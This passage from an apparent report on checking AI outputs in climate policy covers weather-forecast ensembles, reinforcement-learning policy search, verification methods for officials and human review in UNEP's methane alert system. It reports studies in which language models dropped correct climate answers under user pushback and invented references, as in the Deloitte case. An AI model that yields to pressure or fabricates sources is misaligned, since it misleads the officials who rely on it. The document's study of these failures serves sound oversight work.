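That conclusion now looks too general. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison with HRES was unfair. Developers trained the AI models to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average. If temperatures of 35°C and 41°C are equally likely, the best forecast by this measure is 38°C, so the model will never predict that a record of 40°C will be broken. HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict a temperature above the record.

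Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts used to estimate how likely each outcome is. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figure was 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms.

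These results call for caution because they come from a preprint about one variable in one year. The records are relative to 1979–2017, so a model fine-tuned on later years may have had some of these temperatures in its training data. The results also depend heavily on the choice of reference data. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but shared only 317,268. The AI ensembles clearly outperformed the physical ensemble against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the other. The AI ensembles also did better at weather stations, but about half of the records there still exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble.

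The choice of score can also reverse the ranking. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang (who led the study of records) and colleagues (2026) compared HRES with three AI models that issue single forecasts. HRES tended to win when they counted only cases where a record occurred. That method doesn't penalise false alarms, so it favours models that predict extremes readily. The AI models generally did better on scores that took false alarms into account. Their errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

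Which system is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that over the same period the first system has 6 misses and 2 false alarms, and the second has 2 misses and 12 false alarms. Count the harm from a false alarm as 1. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the totals are 62 and 32, so the second system is better. If a miss is only twice as harmful, they are 14 and 16, and the first is better. The two are equal when a miss is 2.5 times as harmful. The choice is again a question of fitness for purpose, because a weather service can't make it until someone decides how much worse it is to miss a heatwave than to raise a false alarm.

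Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI ensemble FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located cyclones better than the physical ensemble in about 90 per cent of 41 cases from 2025, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. It might therefore be a good tool for deciding where to evacuate but a poor guide to which buildings will withstand the storm.

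When an AI model correctly forecasts an event that is unprecedented in one region, that does not show it has learned to extrapolate. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the surrounding area, when the highest value there in the training data was 33. GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's AI model, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The paper attributes the success to learning from those storms and found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker rain near Dubai. AI models may therefore be able to forecast events that are new to one place but fail on events that are new to the whole world.

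If an AI model can't extrapolate five days ahead, there is little reason to expect it to do so over fifty years, but success at five days doesn't show that it can. A weather model starts each forecast from fresh observations, which already reflect the current state of a warming atmosphere. A model that projects rainfall in 2080 has no observations from near that date to start from.

### Searching for policies inside a simulator

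Optimisers are riskier than the predictive models discussed so far, because they use a model's output to choose what to try next. One method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. In climate policy, the trials take place inside an integrated assessment model. At each step, the algorithm receives the simulated state of the economy and the climate and picks a carbon price. The model then moves forward a few years and returns a reward, such as economic welfare minus climate damage. Each run continues to the end of the century, and over many runs the algorithm shifts towards choices that brought higher rewards.

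*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, a model in which each region of the world is a separate learner that can negotiate and trade. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a club of countries that enforces climate action with border tariffs sustained itself in the RICE-N configurations researchers tried. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) provides a common test for algorithms that search for global carbon-price paths in GCAM, a more detailed model. The test covers reinforcement learning, two other kinds of search and a language-model agent. It also records the simulator's response over time so that people can inspect more than the final score.

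The results depend heavily on the set-up. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) reported that different algorithms and reward functions led to very different solutions in the same simulator. In *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024), cooperating agents consistently found paths with lower emissions and a better economy, but agents with opposing rewards rarely did. A minister who sees only the result for cooperating agents might think the model had found a way to solve climate change, when the experimenters had assumed that countries' interests don't conflict.

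Even if the reward is sensible, the algorithm gets it from the simulator, so an error that makes a bad policy look good raises the reward just as a real advantage would. If a simulator omits the cost of closing factories before they wear out, an analyst who tries five moderate carbon taxes may never notice. A search over thousands of tax paths will probably settle on a very steep early tax, because the omission raises the score most there. Tests on the analyst's five paths therefore don't validate the simulator for the optimiser, which causes a distribution shift by moving away from the policies that people have checked.

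Speeding up the search can make this worse. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces a simple climate model with a learned approximation so the algorithm can run more trials. Such an approximation needs to be checked against the original model both on the paths it was trained on and on the paths the search finally selects.

### Why the winning policy looks too good

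Selection inflates scores even when the simulator has no systematic error. Suppose that 100 policies are equally good and each would bring a net benefit of $50 billion. The simulator scores each with an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of $10 billion:

score = true value + error

Each policy has about a 2.3 per cent chance of receiving a score more than two standard deviations too high. Among 100 policies, the chance that at least one has such a score is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The expected error of the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations, so the winner will appear to yield about $75 billion, although it is no better than the rest. The expected error rises to 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 policies and 3.9 for 10,000.

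The ministry can correct this exaggeration by scoring the winning policy again on a model that had no part in choosing it. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's and average zero, the expected new score is $50 billion. The new score can still be off by $10 billion or so, but it is no longer biased upwards. The ministry must report this second score and not resume searching. If it rescored all 100 policies and picked the new winner, that policy's score would be exaggerated for the same reason.

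Usually some policies really are better than others. If true values also vary around $50 billion with a standard deviation of $10 billion, the winner's expected score is about $85 billion and its expected true value is about $68 billion. The winner is better than the average policy, but half of its apparent advantage comes from scoring error. Here too, rescoring the winner gives the right figure on average.

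Independent checks are hard to obtain. Rerunning the same simulator with new random numbers removes chance variation but not the simulator's mistaken assumptions, and a different model may share those assumptions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's 1992 model, inspired numerous later ones. If the errors of two models have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, 60 per cent of the exaggeration remains, and the winning policy in our example still scores about $65 billion despite being no better than the others. A second model with different authors, data and structure is a better check than three models closely related to the first.

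### A validation file for the reviewer

A reviewer can't repeat all these tests but can ask for a short record of them. The table shows what that record might contain for two systems. The heat forecast entries draw on the evidence above, while the carbon-price tool is invented.

| Entry | AI ensemble for heat warnings | Search tool for carbon-price paths |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to issue a heat warning three days ahead | Which three price paths to put before ministers |
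| Range of valid use | Temperature over land, up to five days ahead; no evidence here for rain or wind | Prices that rise no faster than in the tested paths; only policies that the model represents |
| Known failures | About half of station records in 2022 lay above every forecast, according to Wessel and colleagues | Omits the cost of early factory closures, so it favours steep early prices |
| Test data | One year, with rankings that depend on the reference data | Hindcast from 1990 to 2020; winning paths rescored on a second model |
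| Who tested | University researchers, in a preprint | The supplier ran the hindcast; a separate institute did the rescoring |

In daily use, the reviewer will rely mostly on the first two entries. If the tool proposes a price that rises faster than any path in the tests, the reviewer can send it back because the evidence doesn't cover it, without having to find the error. The reviewer can use the last entry to judge how much weight to give the others. A supplier can choose the test years, the reference data and the score, and the weather studies show that changing the score or the reference data can change which model ranks first. The file should therefore record who made those choices and whether they made them before seeing the results. It also needs a date, because updating the model or using it differently can make the tests out of date.

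## How can an official check an AI output before acting on it?

An official may know from a validation file that a system is right nine times out of ten on questions like hers, but she has to verify a particular answer to find out whether it is correct. Because officials can ask language models almost anything, verifying an answer can take anywhere from a minute to several weeks.

### What a check costs

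The blog post *AI human oversight*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, uses the term "solve-verify asymmetry" for the difference in effort between producing an answer and checking it. Suppose an official needs a country's 2019 methane emissions from a 400-page report. Finding the figure might take her an hour, but if an AI system gives her the figure and the page number, she can check it in a minute.

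A synthesis of 500 papers is harder to check. The model may write it in minutes, but an official has to read the papers to know whether it represents them fairly. At 20 minutes each, that takes 167 hours, or about a month of work, which is roughly as long as she would have spent reading them for her own synthesis.

Let H be the hours a job takes by hand, C the hours needed to check the AI's version, and p the share of outputs that fail the check, so that someone has to do the job by hand after all. The expected time with AI is C + pH, and this is less than H only if

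C < (1 − p)H

For the methane figure, C is a sixtieth of H, so the tool saves time even if it is often wrong. For the synthesis, C is about equal to H, so the tool saves no time at any error rate. An office that reports large time savings on work like the synthesis probably isn't checking it in full.

Checking also takes more work when the output claims that something is absent. In Choi's comparison of US city plans, a "yes" came with a page number, so an official can check it by opening one page, but checking a "no" means reading the whole plan, which averages about 112 pages. The same problem arises with optimisers. An analyst can rerun one carbon-price path to check its score, but she would have to repeat the search to check that no better path exists.

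| Output | What a full check takes | Responsible use |
|---|---|---|
| Figure with a page number | Opening the page | Use it once someone has looked |
| Calculation | Redoing it in a spreadsheet | Use it once someone has redone it |
| "No plan mentions this policy" | Reading every plan | Treat it as a lead |
| Synthesis of 500 papers | Reading 500 papers | Ask for a table of findings instead, and sample the rows |

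An office can often make an AI output easier to check by breaking it into parts. If the model fills in one table row per paper, with the main finding and the page it comes from, staff can check as many rows as they have time for and write the conclusion themselves. If an office can't break up an output this way, it has to rely on validation of the system before use, or restrict the output to tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting what to read next.

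### Right nine times in ten, until the user objects

The number of errors an official should expect from an AI depends on what she asks it. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL), covers up to 33 leading models and 13 languages. UNESCO and UCL presented it at COP31 on 16 November 2026. The questions came from nine climate and environmental datasets, two of which the researchers made for the study, according to TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*.

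allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style questions correctly. When researchers showed the models a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the strongest were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Qubit's *Az AI-modellek minimális nyomásra is lelkes klímaszkeptikussá válnak* (2026) reports that the models were right 94.5 per cent of the time about whether a carbon tax reduces warming. They did worst when asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects combined. They averaged 33.8 per cent on that question, and guessing among the three answers would give 33.3 per cent. The correct answers came from En-ROADS, a climate simulator by Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan, as IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models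 Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* explains. En-ROADS can be wrong too, and an average can hide one model that does well. Still, a ministry that asks a chatbot to assemble a package of climate policies needs it to judge how policies interact, which the typical model got right about as often as guessing would.

Accuracy also varies by language. According to allAfrica, it averaged 88.6 per cent in English and was about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It was five points lower in Hindi and Bengali, seven points lower in Urdu and ten points lower in Swahili, where it averaged 78.3 per cent. An official working in Swahili would therefore have about 22 errors to find in every hundred answers, compared with 11 for one working in English. In an older test, Atkins and colleagues compared established risk indices with what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about natural hazards in 191 countries.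 According to AI World's *More legible, less believed* (2026), they found broad agreement on floods and cyclones but less on droughts, and accuracy that varied by region.

The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models ended up agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

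Press accounts disagree about how often AI models changed their answers when users objected. TechCentral.ie reports that eight out of ten models did so after mild disagreement, while Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models did so eight times out of ten. allAfrica makes a narrower claim, that eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. This claim fits best with the other published figure, a fall in accuracy of 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge. If accuracy started near 90 per cent, a little over a third of the right answers changed. Eight-tenths of that is between a quarter and a third, so about seven in ten right answers would have stayed the same after the first objection, which is much better than the headlines suggest but still bad for anyone who wants to rely on the answers.

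Training is part of the cause, because it rewards models for answers that users like. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. An office choosing between two assistants therefore shouldn't favour one for its pleasant manner.

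### Asking the same question in other words

An official can run a small version of the UNESCO test on her own question. She asks it in three separate sessions, first neutrally, then after saying she believes the answer is yes, and then after saying she believes it is no. If the answers follow her stated opinion, she has learned nothing about the subject and should look for an answer elsewhere.

An official needs new sessions because a model can pick up cues from earlier conversation. Global Witness, a campaign group, gave three chatbots two invented users, one with conventional scientific beliefs and one with conspiratorial ones. Neither user said anything about climate. According to Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), Grok told the conspiratorial user that the climate crisis was uncertain and politicised, while MetaAI made similar recommendations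 to both.

The objections in this test should contain no evidence, because a model ought to change its answer when someone shows it a good reason.

The test can expose an unreliable answer, but passing it doesn't prove that the answer is right. A model whose answer is always that two policies reinforce each other will give the same reply to every wording, and will be wrong whenever the policies overlap. A conscientious official who doubts an answer is also likely to argue with it, perhaps mentioning that she has run the energy department for ten years. If the model's answer then changes to match her view, she may take this as confirmation, but the same kind of pressure changed the answers of all 15 models.

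### Following each claim to its source

Source tracing is slower but provides real evidence. The official splits the text into separate claims, opens the source given for each and finds the passage meant to support it. She then compares the claim with the passage, checking details such as the year, unit and place, and looks for any qualifier the model has dropped, such as "may" or "in some cases". For example, a sentence about emissions from Brazil's power stations doesn't support a claim about Brazil's total emissions.

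A link alone is weak evidence for an AI's claim. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 AI answers to questions about the news. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 31 per cent of the answers had significant problems with sourcing, 20 per cent with accuracy and 14 per cent with context. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040, but neither the article nor any such official policy exists. Gemini named a satirical radio segment as its source and linked to a newspaper's video instead. The questions were about news and the models dated from the first half of 2025, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems or to climate reports, but the same faults are worth checking for.

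An AI output is easier to trace if the system keeps a record. *AI human oversight* recommends logging the exact question, the version of the model and the data it used. With such a log, an official can check for faults that the finished text would not show, such as the software cutting off half of her question or using last year's emissions inventory when a newer one was available.

### Invented references, and how many to check

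Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist. The Nerve reports that Grok falsified entire climate studies in the Global Witness tests. New Security Beat (2025) discusses Tobias Ide's finding that AI tools gave fabricated evidence about climate and security without expressing any doubt. The article partly blames users for treating language models like librarians who fetch documents.

The best-documented government case comes from welfare policy. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The book and several other cited works didn't exist, and a quotation from a court judgment was invented. Deloitte repaid part of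 its fee of about A$440,000. In the corrected version, it disclosed its use of a language model and removed 14 of the original 141 references.

Rudge found the problem because he happened to know the field. A department can't count on that, but it can check a random sample. Suppose a draft has 120 references, 4 of them invented, and an official checks 20 at random. The chance that the first one is genuine is 116/120, the chance that the second is too is 115/119, and so on for 20 references. The chance of finding at least one invented reference is

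1 − (116/120 × 115/119 × … × 97/101) ≈ 0.52

She is therefore almost as likely to miss the problem as to find it. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, she would need to check 63 references, more than half the list. If only one reference is invented, a sample of 20 has a 17 per cent chance of including it. Samples work much better when the problem is widespread. If all 14 of the references that disappeared from the Deloitte report were invented, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one.

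If all 20 references in the sample are real, the official can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 16 of the 120 are invented. If even one is invented, she should check the whole list, because this usually means that nobody opened the sources.

Sampling makes little sense when checking only whether the references exist. Looking up a title in a library catalogue takes about a minute, so all 120 take two hours, and software can do most of it. Sampling is more useful for the slower task of reading the sources to see whether they support the claims, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. A sensible official would read every source on which the decision depends and a random selection of the others. It has to be random because people tend to pick the references they recognise, which are the least likely to be fake.

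### Recalculating and asking someone else

An official can quickly recalculate the figures in an AI output, but the recalculation covers only what the official puts into it. Suppose a draft states that a carbon tax would cut emissions by 12 per cent and a solar subsidy by 8 per cent, so the two together would cut them by 20 per cent. A spreadsheet would confirm the sum, but if 5 of the subsidy's 8 points come from coal plants that the tax would close anyway, the true figure is 15 per cent. To find this overlap, someone has to run both policies together in a model that represents them, such as En-ROADS. The result needs the same caution as any other model output, but it accounts for the interaction between the policies.

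A second source helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90 per cent of yes/no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second will expose nine out of ten errors by the first, because it will disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions:

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055

The second chatbot then repeats 55 per cent of the first one's errors and exposes only 45 per cent. The correlation between today's models on climate questions could be lower or higher than assumed here, but developers train them on much the same text and in similar ways, and all 15 in the UNESCO study tended to agree with users. An official statistic or a specialist who hasn't seen the AI's answer is a better second source than another chatbot. A news article on the same topic may not be, since its writer might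 have asked a chatbot too.

### Two AIs argue before a human judge

Some researchers hope to use the persuasiveness of language models to help people judge claims, by having two models argue opposite sides. A false claim should be harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its weak points. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on people with strong prior beliefs. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, and used 121 claims about the disease that experts had already labelled true or false.

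Each judge first recorded an answer and a confidence level. In the debate sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued over three rounds, one for "true" and the other for "false", citing reference sources, and the judge could question either of them. In the comparison sessions, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time. The judge then gave a final answer. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

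| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% correct | 70.1% correct |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' scores by about seven percentage points. The paper's larger figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores with debate and with a single adviser. About half of that gap arises because the adviser lowered their scores. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

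The most worrying result for an official is that only 49 per cent of judges who started with the right answer still had it after hearing a single adviser argue for the wrong one. The adviser had references and a coherent argument, which many people would look for in a trustworthy explanation.

Debate also made confidence more realistic, though still not very realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and the single adviser 0.335, while answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25.

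This doesn't mean that an office should replace its assistant with a debate, because the adviser in the experiment was wrong half the time by design, and real ones do much better on many questions. In the paper, 84 per cent of judges ended up right when the adviser argued for the right answer, compared with 37 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. As a rough estimate from these figures, an adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time would leave about 79 per cent of judges with the right answer, which is better than debate. The two methods break even when the adviser is right about 70 per cent of the time. This assumes that judges would treat a more reliable adviser in the same way, though they might trust it more. On that assumption, debate isn't worth the trouble for textbook climate facts, but it becomes competitive for harder tasks, such as weighing new evidence, where the strongest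 models in the UNESCO study scored 71 to 77 per cent.

The experiment has further limits for climate policy. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges, so the evidence about people comes only from COVID-19 claims. After a debate, three in ten judgments were still wrong. At eleven minutes per claim, a draft with 120 claims would take 22 hours, so an office would have time to debate only the few claims that determine its decision. Each claim in the experiment also had a known answer, true or false. If neither debater understands how two policies interact, a judge gains little from their debate about it.

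### What a check of the claims leaves out

A text can pass all of these checks and still mislead, because they start from the claims it contains and can miss what it leaves out. *Sci2Pol* (2025) compares policy briefs that experts and language models wrote about the same research. In one pair, on fossil fuel subsidy reform, the experts advised governments to start with the most damaging fuels, especially coal, to invest in public transport, and to choose measures that would survive political shocks. The brief by Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, recommended reconsidering approaches and building public support. This advice isn't false, and source tracing would probably find support for it, but it leaves out what a minister would need in order to act.

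Other AI tools may help officials find gaps in an output. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023), human raters who had help from an AI reported more faults in answers about climate change, including missing information. But a second model won't reveal gaps that it shares with the first. In 2023, researchers at the University of British Columbia collected about 1,500 answers to questions about environmental problems from two versions each of ChatGPT and Claude. According to t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude*, the answers rarely mentioned the role of investors, and none mentioned degrowth, the idea of deliberately reducing production and consumption. An official who compared the two companies' chatbots would not have learned that degrowth was missing.

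An office can estimate how many relevant studies an AI search has missed by comparing it with a separate search. For example, an AI might find 40 relevant papers and a librarian, working separately, might find 30, of which 24 are also on the AI's list. The AI has then found 24 of the librarian's 30 papers, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all relevant papers, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four papers are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if both searches favour the same papers, such as those in English, but it takes far less work than a complete search.

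Nothing similar exists for framing. TU Dortmund's *New study on ChatGPT's climate narrative* describes Sommer and von Querfurth's analysis of climate change stories generated by ChatGPT. The stories matched the scientific consensus but gave little space to social questions, such as who causes the problem and who suffers most from it. Such gaps can occur even when every sentence is correct. The UBC researchers feared a "dangerous incrementalism" for the same reason: decision-makers who read only familiar proposals may conclude that no others exist. Calling incrementalism dangerous is itself a political view, and someone who prefers gradual reform would see less of a problem. An official can list options and affected groups herself before she opens the AI's draft, and then look for what is missing. She can also ask people with opposing interests to read it. Both checks take time, and neither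 produces an error rate.

Value judgments have no correct answer to compare them with, so the official's task is to identify them. They are often expressed in words that look technical, and a draft may call a measure "cost-effective", a risk "acceptable" or a transition "fair". Whether a measure is cost-effective can depend on the discount rate, as it did for the minister's carbon price. An official who traces the word to a respectable source learns only which rate somebody else chose. She can state the rate next to the word and leave the choice of rate to the minister.

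## How does human review work in the UN's methane alert system?

Whether an oil field is leaking methane is a question of fact, so people can check an AI system's detections and count how often they are wrong. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count for UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). The paper, since revised, describes the AI, the analysts' work and the results of eleven months in use. Eight of its ten authors are affiliated with the UNEP observatory that runs MARS, so it is an inside account, but it reports the system's errors in unusual detail.

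### From a satellite scene to a notice

On 6 June 2025, strong winds blew out a flare at the Zaggut station in a Libyan oil field, and unburned gas escaped into the air. MARS detected the plume in satellite data.

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain infrared wavelengths. Instruments such as EMIT, which NASA operates on the International Space Station, split the light from each patch of ground into hundreds of narrow bands. Software compares these bands with methane's known absorption pattern and maps where there seems to be extra gas. Roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes can produce a similar pattern, so the map contains many false signals.

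The AI then searches this map and a colour image of the same area for plume-like shapes. It averages the outputs of five neural networks, which the developers trained separately on plumes that MARS analysts had outlined by hand. The networks tend to make different mistakes on unfamiliar terrain, so the average is wrong less often than any single network.

An analyst opens the satellite scene with the AI's plume outlines drawn on it. The display shows the wind speed and direction, and a real plume should stretch downwind from a plausible source. Maps and high-resolution photographs show whether there is a well, pipeline or landfill at that spot, and the satellite's colour image helps where the maps are out of date. For faint plumes, the most useful evidence is often earlier and later images of the same place. A shape that appears in the same position on every date is probably rock or a roof.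 The analyst confirms the real plumes, redraws their outlines if necessary, and deletes the remaining outlines with one click.

At least one more analyst has to verify the plume independently, and a third has to confirm it before UNEP notifies anyone. According to UNEP's website, the notice goes to a contact the government has nominated or, if there is none, to the country's permanent representative to UNEP. The company receives a copy only if it belongs to UNEP's Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting scheme. UNEP used to send a notice for each plume, but in 2025 it began to group plumes by source so that officials can see how often a facility leaks.

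### Seven false flags for each real plume

To see how the AI would perform in daily use, Růžička and colleagues tested several versions on 200 complete EMIT scenes, each about 77 by 75 kilometres. Analysts had found a total of 311 plumes in 105 of the scenes and none in the other 95. The type of ensemble that UNEP deployed detected 207 of the plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms. The share of its flags that were right was

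207 / (207 + 1,501) ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight, and it missed a third of the plumes. If UNEP had sent out every flag as a notice, governments would have received seven false reports for each true one, and many would probably have stopped reading them. Still, the AI makes human review feasible. A simpler method, which flags every spot where the apparent methane exceeds a fixed level, found 225 plumes but raised 79,273 false alarms, or almost 400 per scene.

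The problem had not shown up in tests on small image tiles. Each tile covered about 15 by 15 kilometres, and about half of the tiles contained a plume. A full scene has the area of 24 tiles, most of them empty, so the AI has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Based on the figures above, it raised 7.5 false alarms per scene, or about 0.3 per tile if they are spread evenly. In a test on one tile with a plume and one without, it would produce on average 0.67 correct flags and 0.6 false ones, so about half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in eight on full scenes.

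The false alarms weren't spread evenly. The training tiles came mostly from places with wells, mines or landfills, while full scenes also contain cities, rivers and mountains, which were rare in the training data. This mismatch is called a distribution shift, and the tile scores barely reflected it. When the developers replaced a single network with the ensemble of five, false alarms on full scenes fell from an average of 3,565 to 1,501. The main score on the tiles rose only from 63 to 65 out of 100, so a buyer who saw only the tile scores would have thought the change hardly worth making.

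### Eleven months in operation

The AI processed 25,024 scenes in its first eleven months, from EMIT and two other instruments, Germany's EnMAP and Italy's PRISMA. Analysts verified 2,851 of the plumes it had flagged, and UNEP sent 834 notifications. The second number is much smaller partly because UNEP's notices in 2025 covered only oil and gas, while more than half of the verified plumes came from coal mines, landfills and other sources. Růžička and colleagues also published what happened to the rest of the flags:

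| Instrument | Flags confirmed | Flags rejected | Plumes that only analysts found | Flags not yet reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT | 1,990 | 12,469 | 707 | 81,900 |
| EnMAP | 659 | 14,066 | 248 | 18,507 |
| PRISMA | 202 | 2,203 | 121 | 12,371 |
| Total | 2,851 | 28,738 | 1,076 | 112,778 |

Analysts confirmed about one in eleven of the flags they reviewed, slightly fewer than in the test. They confirmed one in seven flags from EMIT images but only one in 22 from EnMAP images. The developers had trained the AI on EMIT images and used it on the other two instruments without retraining, so reviewers of EnMAP images had to reject more than three times as many false alarms for each real plume.

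Analysts had not verified every flag, and for each one they had reviewed, more than three were still waiting. The Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026) quotes a July 2026 UNEP report as saying that MARS analysts "verify all AI-flagged detections", which may well be true of every plume that reaches a notice. Some of the waiting flags are in scenes where an analyst confirmed one plume and left the rest, so someone may have glanced at them. Analysts also probably opened the most promising scenes first, which would leave fewer real plumes among the remainder. But even if only one waiting flag in a hundred is real, the AI has found more than 1,100 plumes that nobody has acted on.

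According to UNRIC, UNEP also claims in its July 2026 report that AI allows analysts to process 12 to 15 times more data, and that it identified 80 to 85 per cent of confirmed detections before experts reviewed them. The first figure measures the volume of work, not its accuracy. The second is somewhat higher than the 73 per cent calculated from the table (2,851 out of 3,927), perhaps because UNEP's figure covers more satellites. Both percentages leave out plumes that neither the AI nor the analysts found. They can also rise without any improvement in the AI. If analysts have more scenes to review and spend less time searching outside the AI's outlines, they will find fewer of the plumes it missed, and its share of confirmed detections will increase.

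### What the analysts can and can't catch

Much of this design is sound. The analysts have evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as the wind and earlier images, so they can establish that a flag is wrong. They also reject flags routinely, and someone who turns down ten for each one they confirm has little reason to assume that the next is right. A flag that nobody confirms doesn't lead to a notice. A bank officer who sees only a mark on a deforestation map lacks both the independent evidence and the routine of rejecting flags.

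However, if a faint plume lies among twenty false alarms, an analyst who clears the scene with one click can delete the plume too, and the statistics will then count it as a false alarm. How often this happens is unknown, because Růžička and colleagues give no error rate for the analysts. They suggest that future research compare MARS labels with NASA's to measure how far experts agree.

The AI learned from the analysts' labels, and those labels are also the answer key in every test of it. If the AI flags a real plume that the analysts overlooked, it is marked as a false alarm, and a plume that both overlook doesn't show up in the results at all. Engineers could measure both kinds of failure by releasing a known amount of gas without telling the analysts where or when. UNEP has released the data and code, so outsiders can repeat the published tests, but they would be using the same labels.

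Misses are much harder to count than false alarms because someone has to find the plume first. The AI missed 37 per cent of the known coal plumes but only 21 per cent of those from oil and gas. Růžička and colleagues point out that coal mines are often in mountains, where plumes have different shapes, and that the training data contained few of them. But they add that UNEP was surveying coal mines systematically during those months. If analysts had searched oil fields as thoroughly, they might have found more misses there too. UNEP doesn't regard plumes that analysts find without the AI as "a lapse in the system", The Gleaner reports, because developers use them to improve it. They are still misses, though, and they tend to be the smaller plumes.

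Location data reduced false alarms in tests, but developers kept it out of the deployed AI because the networks might have memorised where earlier leaks were. The analysts do see the location and its history. This helps them judge a doubtful plume, but could lead them to expect leaks at familiar sites and overlook them elsewhere.

### A system that sends one alert every two days

Some evidence of this problem comes from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has its own catalogue of methane plumes. Three people in turn review each plume before NASA publishes it. Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, searched two years of NASA's archive with a more selective system. It starts with the MARS networks' outlines and adds a physical test. It compares the light inside each outline with light from similar ground just outside it, and checks whether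 the difference matches methane's absorption pattern. A dune may be shaped like a plume, but it is unlikely to pass this test.

In about 46,000 scenes from 2024 and 2025, the system produced 646 high-confidence flags. NASA's first reviewer had already marked 399 of these, and 366 of those had been published. Of the 247 new flags, a manual check confirmed 157 as real plumes, found 37 unconvincing and left 53 unresolved. Human reviewers had therefore found and published 366 of the 523 confirmed plumes, or about 70 per cent.

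The study attributes the missed plumes to confirmation bias and ambiguous images. Analysts who are short of time look where they have found leaks before. They are more willing to accept an ambiguous plume next to an industrial site and tend to reject one in the wilderness, even though a pipeline may have been built there since the map was made. The study didn't measure how much each cause contributed. The people who checked the 157 plumes presumably knew that the software had flagged them, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

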